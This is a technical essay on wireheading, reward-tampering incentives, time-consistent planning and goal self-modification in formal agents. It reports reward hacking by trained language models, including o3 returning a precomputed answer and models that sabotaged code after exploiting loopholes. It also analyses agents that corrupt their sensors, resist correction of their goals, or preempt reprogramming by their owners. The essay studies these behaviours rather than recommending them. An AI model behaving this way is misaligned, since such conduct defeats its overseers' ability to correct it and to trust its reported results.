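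Dewey replied that the agent may be able to alter its utility function, but needs a motive to do so. He asked how the change would bring about a future that the agent's current function scores highly. The reply seems right, because "make the number large" could mean choosing the action with the highest number or acting to raise the number the hardware later displays. A chess program does only the first, assigning a number to each possible move and playing the move with the highest one. Welch's argument would apply to a machine built to do the second, but either kind of machine could have hardware that calculates utility.

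Tim Tyler was more worried about "fake utility". He asked how a designer could tell a system to maximise temperature rather than some proxy for temperature or perception of it. Dewey's argument doesn't answer this, because an agent can preserve its original goal even if that goal was about the thermometer from the start. Tyler also pointed out that either kind of agent, given a suitable function, can produce any finite sequence of actions in response to its inputs, and he doubted that the two designs behave differently. Hibbard independently made nearly the same point. The two designs can therefore produce the same behaviours, but a particular goal could still lead to tampering under only one of them. Dewey admitted that his explanation of wireheading had not convinced his critics and that he needed to strengthen the argument.

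### Evaluating plans without creating a new target

Demski and Garrabrant explain the appeal of Dewey's design by describing a series of attempts to protect a reward button. If programmers press a button when AIXI does something they like, AIXI has reason to take control of the button. It might behave well during training and seize the button after deployment. The programmers could instead build the button into the agent as a sealed box that works out what reward people would want to give and punishes attempts to modify the box. But if the agent's goal is to get high outputs from the box, it still gains by defeating these protections.

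The solution is for the agent to predict the outcome of each plan before acting and have the box evaluate that outcome. A plan to hack the box then scores badly, because the unhacked box evaluates it. Demski and Garrabrant say that with this change the problem "vanishes", by which they mean that the agent no longer has a motive to hack the box. The designer must still specify a utility function or a way for the agent to learn one.

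Having an agent learn its goal can bring back the problem of sensor deception in another form. If the goal is to satisfy human preferences, the agent has to identify humans in its model of the world, and mistakes there may lead it to satisfy something else. Even if it identifies humans correctly, it might change their preferences. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An agent that values whatever people end up wanting may have a reason to give them the drug, since their new desires are easier to satisfy.

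The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* shows why an agent that learns its goal must account for what it will learn later. A drone must deliver a sandwich to you, and initially thinks you are equally likely to be at home or at the office. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking your location subtracts 0.1. If the drone scores both destinations by its present, uncertain goal, each is worth 0.5 whatever the check reveals, so checking seems to reduce the total to 0.4. If it instead scores each possible future by the goal that the evidence in that future would support, checking is worth 0.9, so it checks.

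Dewey's value learner uses this second method. Its rule for deciding which evidence supports which goal stays fixed, so at a higher level it still evaluates every history with one current utility function. Whether the agent gains by manufacturing evidence therefore depends on the rule. The post proposes testing this by asking whether pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains would increase the agent's expected utility. If it would, the rule treats manufactured evidence as genuine.

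One remedy in the post is for the agent to predict changes to its goal with a model that leaves out its own influence on them. The model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the agent uses it to evaluate plans. The agent would then have no reason to rewrite anyone's brain, because it would plan as though doing so had no effect on its goal. The post concedes that this is a strange kind of doublethink, but compares it to how people reason about moral information. Dewey's value learner is also hard to approximate on a real computer without losing its good properties.

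### When the agent's model is wrong

*Model-based Utility Functions* claims that an agent whose utility is defined on the states of its model will avoid the delusion box, because the agent needs accurate observations to know how to act. In one of its examples, three hidden true-or-false variables usually follow a repeating cycle, but one of them has a 1% chance of flipping unexpectedly at each step. The agent can observe two of the variables and must match the third, which copies one of those two one step later. The agent always matches it correctly while observing them.

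If the agent overrides its sensors, it misses the flips and its estimates get worse. After 70 steps without real observations, 40 of the 70 possible flips affect the value it has to match, and its guess is right if an even number of those flips occurred. The probability of this is

$$\frac{1+0.98^{40}}{2}\approx0.72.$$

The agent therefore has a reason to keep observing. The paper acknowledges that this reason disappears in a deterministic environment once the agent has an accurate model, because it can predict everything without observing. Such an agent wouldn't gain by deceiving itself, since a false reading doesn't change the variable in its goal, but it wouldn't lose anything either. Even in the example, a single step without observations adds only a 1% chance of one mistake, so a small benefit from overriding the sensors could outweigh that risk.

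An agent gains nothing from a false reading only if its model distinguishes the reading from the thing it measures. In the simpler example with the variable $s$, suppose the agent never overrides its sensor during training, and so never learns the distinction. Its best model might contain only the display, and the designer's specification would then refer to the display. If the agent later discovers the override, it can give itself what it regards as a perfect score, even though its guesses about $s$ are now no better than chance. If it never releases the override, it won't see the evidence that would correct its model.

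Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures that are much simpler than wireheading. That is true, but errors about sensors are especially dangerous for an agent that searches for the best plan, because the more plans it considers, the more likely it is to find one that its model overrates. Suppose the robot knows 100 ways to leave the floor dirty, and for each there is an independent 2% chance that its model wrongly predicts a perfectly clean floor. The chance that the robot rates at least one of them above scrubbing is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

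### Learning a goal from a reward that the agent could corrupt

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to combine the convenience of rewards with a goal about the world. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function $u^*$. A person observes the state $s$ and sends an *inner reward* $\check r=u^*(s)$. The agent receives

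$$r=d_s(\check r),$$

where the *delusion function* $d_s$ describes the condition of the agent's sensors in state $s$. For an intact sensor, $d_s(\check r)=\check r$. For a sensor that the agent has fixed at 1, $d_s(\check r)=1$ whatever the person sends.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The distribution $B$ gives the probability $B(s\mid a)$ that action $a$ leads to state $s$ and the probability $B(r\mid s)$ of receiving reward $r$ there. The distribution $C$ gives each candidate utility function $u$ a prior probability $C(u)$. After receiving a reward, the agent keeps the candidates for which $u(s)=r$ and discards the rest. Write $\hat u(s,r)$ for the average utility of state $s$ under the candidates that remain, weighted by their updated probabilities $C(u\mid s,r)$. The value of an action is the expected value of this average:

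$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,\hat u(s,r).$$

Using reward as evidence about the utility function doesn't yet prevent wireheading. Every candidate utility function $u$ that is consistent with reward $r$ has $u(s)=r$, so the average utility after the update is always $r$. The agent therefore makes the same choices as an ordinary reward-maximiser.

In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, an agent can reach a neutral position or lose. The correct candidate utility function, $u_1$, assigns 0 to the neutral position and −1 to losing, while another candidate, $u_2$, assigns them 0 and 1. The agent starts with $C(u_1)=2/3$ and $C(u_2)=1/3$. If it loses and fixes its sensor at 1, the reward appears to prove that $u_2$ is correct, which makes losing worth 1. The agent therefore prefers creating false evidence for $u_2$, the easier goal, to reaching the neutral position, which is worth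 0, even though $u_1$ was more probable at the start.

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to *consistency-preserving* actions. An action $a$ qualifies if, for every state it might lead to and every reward $r$,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s),\qquad\text{where}\qquad C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u:\,u(s)=r}C(u).$$

The rewards the agent expects to receive must match those it would expect if its sensors were intact. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 violates this requirement, because the agent is certain to receive 1, while its beliefs about the goal give that reward a probability of 1/3.

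The main theorem follows in a few steps. For an action that passes the test, we can replace $B(r\mid s)$ with $C(r\mid s)$ when averaging over rewards:

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=C(u).$$

On average, the agent expects its beliefs about the goal to stay the same, though a particular reward can still change them. Looking in the fridge should not by itself raise your expectation of finding milk, but seeing milk there should. Substituting this result into the value of an action gives

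$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The formula no longer includes the reward, so the agent can't raise an action's value by corrupting the reward. In the chess example, losing honestly is worth $-2/3+1/3=-1/3$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The test doesn't identify every broken sensor. In the neutral position, both candidates predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes. Everitt and Hutter say that in the losing position, a sensor that is stuck at 0 or reverses the sign of the reward also passes. This seems wrong by their own definition, because the reversed sensor gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, not 1/3, and the stuck sensor always gives 0, which neither candidate allows. If the two candidates were equally probable, the reversed sensor would pass, and the agent would then learn the opposite of what the person meant. The theorem removes the agent's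 incentive to break the sensor in this way, but it doesn't stop an accident or another person from doing it. Everitt and Hutter rely on the assumption that sensors stay intact unless the agent deliberately corrupts them.

A small simulation also tested the idea, using 20 states that combined five conditions of the world with four conditions of the sensor. The sensor could be intact, reverse the reward, always report −3, or always report 3. There were ten candidate utility functions, and each agent could move directly to any state. The ordinary reward agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The restricted agent accurately recovered the prior over utility functions from two well-chosen states with intact sensors. Under most settings, the restriction allowed only states with intact sensors. This confirms that the method works as intended when the designer can identify suitable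 states in advance. The theory covers only one action followed by one reward, and how to construct matching beliefs $B$ and $C$ in a realistic environment is still an open problem.

Everitt and Hutter's appendix also shows that a state-based utility can itself reward wireheading. The sensor is part of the world, so a function of the complete state could simply score the sensor's reading:

$$u(s)=d_s(u'(s)),$$

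where $u'$ generates the inner reward. An agent with this goal will fix its sensor at the maximum. To avoid this, the utility must depend only on the part of the state that excludes the condition of the sensor. An approximate version is enough to keep the incentive small: if the condition of the sensor can change the utility by at most $\varepsilon$, it can change the value of an action by at most $\varepsilon$. But a goal about the sensor always fits the rewards the agent receives, so no amount of reward data can rule it out. The designer has to exclude it from the candidates or give it a low prior probability.

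### Reward hacking in trained models

Training modern language models on imperfect scores can produce behaviour similar to that of Ring and Orseau's agents, even though the models don't choose actions by applying Ring and Orseau's formulas. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed training in which human evaluators see only part of what an AI does. In one example, an AI installing software can hide error messages from the log that evaluators will judge. They proved that, under their model of the evaluators, training can favour policies that make results look better than they are, or that sacrifice real performance to make good work more visible.

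Exploiting an automated score, often called *reward hacking*, also occurs in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 did this in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the research tasks partly because the model could see the scoring code. In one run, o3 was supposed to make a program faster, but instead it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned that.

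These results show that a model will sometimes exploit a score, but not that it values the score itself. AIXI observes its reward and plans to get more of it. A language model usually doesn't observe its reward during training. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, which reinforces whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. That could be a habit of writing code for particular tests, a goal of passing tests, or a goal of obtaining reward, and all three could produce the same score.

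In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks with known loopholes. The models that learned to exploit the loopholes also behaved badly in unrelated evaluations, such as by sabotaging code. When the training instructions described reward hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked more than 99% of the time, but their bad behaviour in other evaluations fell by 75–90%. The rate of hacking is therefore a poor guide to what else a model has learned. A better test of whether a model values its reward would offer it an unfamiliar way to raise the recorded reward that also made it fail the tests it had learned to pass.

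## Whether plans stay consistent over time

Most plans take several steps, so it matters whether an agent will still want to follow its plan later. An agent is *time-consistent* if the plan it judges best now is still the one it judges best later, unless it has learned something unexpected. A plan can include instructions for different observations, so a robot that planned to stop scrubbing once the floor looked clean is still following its plan when it stops.

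### Why one fixed utility gives consistent plans

Suppose an agent has a utility function $u$ on complete trajectories and judges every policy by its expected utility. We can group the trajectories by the interaction history $h$ that the agent will have at some later step:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,\mathbb{E}[u(\tau)\mid h,\pi].$$

A policy that is best at the start must include a best continuation after every history it might produce. Suppose $\pi$ is best at the start, but after some history $h$ that $\pi$ might produce, a different continuation has higher expected utility. Then the agent could have planned from the start to follow $\pi$ everywhere except after $h$, and to switch to the better continuation there. The switch raises one term of the expected-utility sum and leaves the others unchanged, so $\pi$ wasn't the best policy.

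This argument requires the agent to keep the same $u$ and to update its beliefs by conditioning on what has happened. It doesn't require $u$ to be a sum of rewards or to satisfy the axioms behind Markov reward. One example is the robot that should deliver a parcel in the evening only if it promised to in the morning. The promise is still part of the trajectory in the evening, so the robot evaluates delivery just as it did when it made the plan.

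### A horizon that moves

An agent's plans can become inconsistent over time if it scores each moment separately and weights the scores by their distance from the present. Suppose an agent counts rewards only at the current step and the next two. At step 2 it can either take a reward of 3 immediately or wait for a reward of 5 at step 4. At step 1 it plans to take the 3, because step 4 is too far ahead to count. At step 2 the reward of 5 does count, so the agent changes its plan and waits.

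| When the agent evaluates the options | Steps it counts | Taking 3 at step 2 | Waiting for 5 at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | 5 |

At step 1 the agent plans to take the 3, because step 4 is beyond its planning horizon. At step 2 it prefers to wait, although it has learned nothing new. If it can predict this change at step 1, it will give up any amount less than 3 for a device that forces it to take the 3. If it gives up 1, it ends up with a total of 2 instead of 5.

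A fixed final step avoids the problem. An agent that always counts rewards up to step 3 takes the reward of 3, and one that always counts up to step 4 waits for the reward of 5, so both keep to their plans. AIXI is consistent in this respect if its last step $m$ stays fixed but, as a commenter on Heinisch's post pointed out, not if $m$ moves forward over time.

In the worst case, a moving horizon leaves an agent with nothing. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that counts only rewards at the current step and the next. It can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward is worth $t/(t+1)$ at step $t$. At step 1, it prefers to wait for 2/3 at step 2 rather than take 1/2 immediately. At step 2, it prefers to wait for 3/4 at step 3, and so on, so it never collects anything. An agent that instead discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step plans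 to collect at step 3, and does so.

People can be inconsistent in a similar way. Lattimore and Hutter cite research in which many people preferred \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but 30 days later preferred \$100 immediately to \$110 the next day. *Hyperbolic discounting* can explain the reversal. It gives a reward $n$ days away the weight $1/(1+\kappa n)$, where a higher $\kappa$ means less patience. With $\kappa=0.2$, the \$110 is initially worth 15.3 and the \$100 14.3. Thirty days later, the \$110 is worth 91.7 and the \$100 is worth 100.

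### The condition on discounting

Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$, so that it maximises the expected value of $\sum_{t\ge k}d_t^k r_t$. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent's plans are consistent in every environment exactly when, for each $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d_t^k=\alpha_k d_t^1\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k.$$

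The agent may multiply all its remaining weights by the same positive number, but it can't change their ratios. This condition is sufficient because such scaling doesn't affect which plan is best. To see why it is necessary, consider a reward at step 5 and another at step 8, sized so that the agent is indifferent between them at step 1. If the ratio of the two weights later changes, the agent will no longer be indifferent, and a slightly different pair of rewards would make it reverse its choice.

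The moving horizon violates the condition. At step 1, the agent gives step 2 a weight of 1 and step 4 a weight of 0, and at step 2 it gives both a weight of 1. No single multiplier turns the first pair of weights into the second.

Economists and computer scientists often assume that a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is, so a reward $n$ steps away has weight $w(n)$. For $k=2$, the condition becomes $w(t-2)=\alpha_2\,w(t-1)$, so every extra step of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor, $\gamma=1/\alpha_2$. This gives $w(n)=w(0)\gamma^n$, which is geometric discounting. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that no other discount function of this kind is consistent, and Lattimore and Hutter derive his result from their more general condition.

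An agent with geometric discounting waits for the 5 if $5\gamma^2>3$, or $\gamma$ greater than about 0.775. One step earlier, both options are worth $\gamma$ times as much, so the agent still ranks them the same way. An agent that expected to die with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and cared about nothing afterwards, would use the same weights.

Other discount functions can be consistent if the weights depend on dates rather than delays. Suppose a reward at step $t$ always has weight $1/t^2$. At step 1, a reward ten steps away counts for 1/121 as much as an immediate one, but at step 100 it counts for about 83% as much. The agent becomes more patient as it ages but never changes its plan, because the ratio between the weights of any two dates stays the same. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a function that combines consistency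 with a growing horizon in this way. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines time-consistent discounting by a single fixed sequence of weights, with geometric discounting as an example.

An agent that meets the condition therefore has a fixed utility over whole trajectories, $\sum_t d_t^1r_t$. At step $k$ the earlier rewards are already settled, and the agent maximises the rest of the same sum, multiplied by $\alpha_k$. This holds whether the rewards come from observations or world-states. "The floor is clean at six o'clock" is a consistent goal, but "the floor is clean an hour from now" can lead a robot to put off cleaning forever if it resets the deadline at every step.

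Small departures from the condition do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the resulting loss, judged by the agent's initial weights, is at most the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times, plus an arbitrarily small term. Rounding errors are therefore not a serious problem, and neither is ignoring rewards so distant that they have almost no weight. Game-playing programs often use a moving horizon, searching a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble in practice.

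### Living with inconsistent preferences

An agent that knows its preferences will change may not be able to commit itself to its current plan. Suppose the agent in the first example can't buy the device, but can take a reward of 1 at step 1 and end the run. If it wrongly expects to follow its plan, it turns down the 1 because it expects to get 3 at step 2. If it correctly predicts that it will wait until step 4, it takes the 1, because at step 1 it doesn't yet count the 5 it would get by waiting.

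Lattimore and Hutter model this kind of foresight as a game in which a different player chooses the action at each step. They look for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a policy from which no player would gain by deviating alone, whatever has happened so far. They prove that at least one always exists under their assumptions, though there may be several. The agent that keeps postponing its reward has two. In one, it collects the reward at odd-numbered steps, so it gets 1/2 at step 1. In the other, it collects at even-numbered steps, so it gets 2/3 at step 2. In this second equilibrium, the first player waits because it prefers 2/3 to 1/2, and the second collects because it knows that the third won't.

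The first player can choose the better equilibrium by waiting, but the theory has no general rule for which equilibrium the players should choose. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use consistent discounting.

### Whether a risk still counts after it has passed

The argument for consistent plans relies on the fact that once the agent has reached history $h$, what would have happened after any other history doesn't matter. This is true of expected utility because it is a sum, and changing one term doesn't change the value of another. Some preferences can't be split into independent terms like this.

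The robot's owner who accepts at most half a breakage on average has preferences like this. When a coin toss will decide between the plan she picks and the careful plan, she picks the hasty one, because the average stays within her limit. If the coin selects her plan and she then considers only what can still happen, the hasty plan is now certain to cause a breakage, so she changes her mind.

Sarin and Wakker (1998) note that naive use of theories other than expected utility leads to such inconsistencies, but that economists disagree about whether more careful use can avoid them. The economist Peter Hammond used the problem to argue for expected utility. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived it from premises about how an agent should behave in *decision trees*, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist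 Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a plain-language summary of the proof that an AI model wrote and that Hammond reportedly called very good. The main premises are:

- Only consequences matter. If two trees make the same consequences possible, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
- What an agent should do at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree ahead.
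- The theory applies to every possible finite tree with consequences of the relevant kind.

These premises imply that preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. Adding continuity gives expected utility.

Gul and Lantto (1990) show in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* how independence follows. Suppose an agent chooses lottery $p$ over lottery $q$. Now suppose a chance event comes first, so that the agent reaches this choice with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise gets lottery $r$. If only the future matters, the agent still chooses $p$ when it reaches the choice. If its behaviour also fits one ranking of complete plans, then $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r$ must rank above $\alpha q+(1-\alpha)r$, which is what independence requires.

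Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected the assumption that only the future matters. Gul and Lantto report that he thought this assumption presupposes that possible events can be evaluated separately, which people with non-expected-utility preferences reject. For these people, a risk that didn't materialise is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant.

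To apply this idea, let $V$ score complete lotteries. An agent that reaches the choice between $p$ and $q$ should compare $V(\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r)$ with $V(\alpha q+(1-\alpha)r)$, even though $r$ can no longer happen. This is the same comparison it made at the start, so its later choice always agrees with its plan. The robot's owner sticks to the hasty plan because she still counts the chance she had of getting the careful one. An agent can therefore be time-consistent without maximizing expected utility, provided it applies a fixed standard to its whole plan and remembers the risks it has already faced.

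### What belongs in the consequence

Machina's best-known example is about a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but prefers tossing a coin to choosing herself. If one child wins and she considers only her present options, she will want to toss the coin again. Machina thinks she should give the treat to the winner, because the loser has already had a fair chance.

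Hammond's framework can accommodate this preference if the consequence includes how the child got the treat. Her winning it in a fair toss can then be worth more than her mother choosing her, so the mother gains nothing by tossing again. As Grilo's summary emphasises, anything that should affect the decision has to be part of the consequence, including regret or the decision process itself. Hammond's argument is therefore compatible with a utility over trajectories, and it supports a utility over final states only if nothing else matters.

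This move creates a problem for Hammond's proof, which requires that any consequence can appear in any possible tree. A treat won in a fair toss can't be a consequence in a tree without a toss. The more detail the consequences include, the fewer trees make sense, and the proof may depend on some of the trees that are ruled out.

A utility function over trajectories also can't represent every preference that Machina would allow. Suppose the coin selects the hasty plan and the robot breaks something. The owner accepts this if the robot would have followed the careful plan had the coin landed the other way, but not if it would have followed the hasty plan either way. The same events happen in both cases, so the function must give both the same score. To represent her preference, it would have to score the robot's whole policy or the lottery that policy produces.

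*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) restates Hammond's argument in terms of regret. It uses the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a man buying a car for \$2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio for \$93.85 because the difference seems trivial, but realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond argues that a rational agent avoids consequences it could have predicted it would regret, and that preferences like those Machina defends are therefore irrational.

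This argument is convincing for the radio, but less so for the mother or the owner, who don't regret following their plans if they still count the risks they have already borne. Hammond's framework excludes this response by assumption, because it gives an agent one ranking of consequences for each uncertain event, whatever tree the choice appears in. Someone who already thinks that only the future matters will accept the argument, but it gives Machina little reason to change his mind.

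Gul and Lantto look for a compromise. They propose that an option that was best at first should still be best later if it is still available and the agent has gained no new options. They also propose that an agent should be able to choose separately what to do in each case. For example, suppose two plans for getting to work are equally good. One is to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, and the other is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Then driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny should be just as good.

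For consistent agents with continuous preferences that favour better prospects, both proposals are equivalent to *betweenness*, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries to be indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Betweenness is weaker than independence, but the mother violates it because she prefers the coin toss to giving the treat to either child. Gul and Lantto suggest that such cases depend on fairness and may matter less for a theory of choice under risk. But fairness can matter to a robot's owner too, and Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that similar questions about consistency apply to preferences for fairness.

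Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, takes a different approach, arguing that a test of consistency should use the events the decision-maker actually has in mind and plans for, rather than a list someone else has fixed in advance. He applies this to people who treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones, whose preferences other economists had thought incompatible with consistency.

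### Agents that can change their own goals

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent can't rewrite its own preferences. *Model-based Utility Functions* considers an agent that chooses both an action and the policy it will use next, and proves that this agent won't change its policy if it discounts geometrically at a constant rate, changes policy only for a strict improvement, and acts in an environment that can't read or alter its program.

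The proof works by contradiction. Suppose replacing the current policy $\pi^*$ with another policy $\pi'$ would give a strictly higher value. Then $\pi'$ must do better than $\pi^*$ after at least one observation. But after every observation, $\pi^*$ already chooses the best combination of action and next policy from a set that includes whatever $\pi'$ would choose, so $\pi'$ can't do better.

Hibbard concludes that the agent won't modify its utility function or its discounting. This depends on the assumption about discounting, because an agent with a moving horizon may want to rewrite itself. Making its last step permanent would have the same effect as the device that forces it to take the 3. Hibbard's agent can still learn by comparing its models with past observations to improve its predictions, which is already part of how it works, and it may still want better sensors or more computing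 power.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied what happens under different ways of evaluating such changes. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world along with its next utility function or policy. Let $u_t$ be its present utility function, $h'$ the history after the next observation, and $\pi_{t+1}$ the policy it will have next. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions:

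$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}}&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\text{hedonistic},\pi}(h')\big],\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}}&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\text{ignorant},\pi}(h')\big],\\
Q^{\text{realistic}}&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\text{realistic},\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes it will keep following its present policy however it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its future actions from the policy it will actually have.

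In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. With one game left, the agent has a 0.7 chance of winning if it keeps its original utility function, but only a 0.1 chance if it replaces it, because it will then have no reason to choose good moves.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting the goal | Result |
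|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.7 | 1 | Rewrites the goal |
| Ignorant | 0.7 | 0.7 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 0.7 | 0.1 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that rewriting the goal in this way is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. Afterwards, the agent may care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores, or may not care what happens to it. An ignorant agent has no reason to rewrite its goal or to avoid rewriting it, so it might damage itself by accident.

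Their main theorem concerns the realistic agent. If its initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, then after every history $h$ that actually occurs, its policy at that time, $\pi_t$, satisfies

$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(h\,\pi_t(h))=Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(h\,\pi_1(h)).$$

The subscript 1 means that both sides use the original utility function. The agent may rewrite its program, perhaps to run faster, but its new policy always acts at least as well as the old one would have, judged by the original goal. This is because choosing a worse successor would itself be a bad action. Every observation has some chance of occurring, so a policy that would respond badly to even one of them has a lower expected value.

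This theorem improves on Hibbard's result by dropping the assumption that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption makes Hibbard's statement hold even for ignorant agents, because it stops them from making changes they are indifferent to. But the new theorem assumes that the agent already knows how each action would modify it. It also doesn't cover an agent that keeps its utility function but hacks the chess program to report a win. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original goals, since that is what they maximise. The result is still useful because it identifies what a designer has to get right.

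### When keeping the original goal is a problem

An agent that protects its goal is safe only if the goal is good. If the designers made a mistake in the goal, a realistic agent has a reason to resist correction. If it learns values by changing its utility function over time, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run and its present model may not show the benefits.

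Even if it can't prevent a change, a realistic agent may try to limit the effects. In an example from the discussion of Heinisch's post, an agent chooses A or B twice, and a program will change its payoffs between the two choices:

| Choices | Original payoff | New payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An ignorant agent chooses A because it expects to choose A again and get 10. After its goal changes, it chooses B instead, and A followed by B is worth −1 by its original goal. A hedonistic agent also chooses A, because it expects to choose B later and get 10 by its new goal. A realistic agent chooses B first. It knows that it will choose B later whatever it does now, and two Bs are worth 1 by its original goal. It therefore gives up a possible 10 under the new goal to limit its loss under the old one. Owners who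 reprogram such a robot might find that it has already made their new goal harder to achieve.

These results don't show that every rational agent must preserve its goals. One philosophical objection is that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. It may do everything the goal requires until the change, and afterwards it no longer has the goal. This objection has some force against the claim that abandoning a goal is always irrational, but it doesn't affect the realistic agent, which would be rewriting its goal while it still has it and predicts that the goal will be achieved less well as a result. The hedonistic agent gives a simpler reason to doubt the general claim, because it maximises its value function perfectly by giving up its goal.

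A fixed goal can also permit correction. Dewey's value learner can revise its beliefs about what is valuable without replacing its utility function. Everitt and colleagues assume that the utility function doesn't depend on the agent's modifications to itself. If a designer drops that assumption, a utility function over trajectories can favour accepting changes that people make, much as the paperclip-making AI's goal favoured human control. The designer then has to specify which changes count as legitimate before the agent starts protecting the goal.

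## How much behaviour each kind of goal can explain

A utility function over trajectories can favour accepting changes to an agent's goal or resisting them, and clean floors or dirty ones. A designer who knows what she wants can use this freedom. But knowing only that an agent has a utility function of this kind doesn't help an observer predict what it will do next, because every possible behaviour fits some such function.

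To *rationalise* a behaviour is to find a utility function of a given kind under which that behaviour is optimal. This is always possible, because a function that scores everything 0 makes all behaviour optimal, whatever the function's domain. A more informative test is whether some function of that kind makes the behaviour better than every alternative.

### A utility function to fit any policy

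Utility functions on complete interaction histories pass even this stricter test, for any policy $\pi$ that doesn't choose at random. Give a history utility 1 if every action in it is the one $\pi$ prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise:

$$U_\pi(a_1o_1\dots a_mo_m)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_k=\pi(a_1o_1\dots a_{k-1}o_{k-1})\text{ for every }k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The expected utility of a policy is then the probability that its actions never differ from those of $\pi$. That probability is 1 for $\pi$ and less than 1 for any policy that might act differently. The construction works equally well for a robot that spins on the spot all day and one that cleans floors.

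Dewey included this construction in a draft of his 2011 paper. He had argued that reward-maximisers share a typical pattern of behaviour. The construction shows that agents with observation-utility functions have no such pattern, because every possible agent behaves exactly like some agent with such a function.

The construction shows that defining utility over complete histories rules out no behaviour, because this only requires the two agents to behave identically. As an account of how an agent works, it is open to the fair objection that a machine built this way would have to work out what $\pi$ does, label that action with utility 1 and then select it, and that the last two steps add nothing.

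In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a similar construction to argue against the idea that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that intelligent agents pursue goals in any ordinary sense. Some arguments about AI risk rely on that idea. A robot that twitches forever satisfies all four of the theorem's conditions if its preferences are about histories.

Shah's version scores each step separately, giving 1 whenever the latest action matches the policy $\pi$. This needs a correction if a run can end early. Suppose $\pi$ requires a robot to switch itself off at the first step and, if it is still running, to scrub for the other nine steps of the day. A robot that obeys gets 1 point and stops. A robot that scrubs at the first step misses that point but can get the next nine by continuing to scrub, as $\pi$ prescribes. So $\pi$ is not optimal under the function that was supposed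 to rationalise it. The function must instead give 0 at every step from the first deviation onward. $U_\pi$ already rules out later gains after a deviation because it scores the whole history at once. If every run lasts equally long, a robot gains nothing by deviating and both versions work.

Policies that choose at random are a partial exception. A function can assign scrubbing and dusting the same highest value at some step. A robot that tosses a coin between them is then optimal, but so is one that always scrubs.

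### Eight plans in a two-state world

Narrower domains do rule things out, and in a small enough world we can count how much. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch. The agent starts in A and acts three times, so it has eight plans, each of which produces a different sequence of states:

| Plan | States after each step |
|---|---|
| Stay, stay, stay | A, A, A |
| Stay, stay, switch | A, A, B |
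| Stay, switch, stay | A, B, B |
| Stay, switch, switch | A, B, A |
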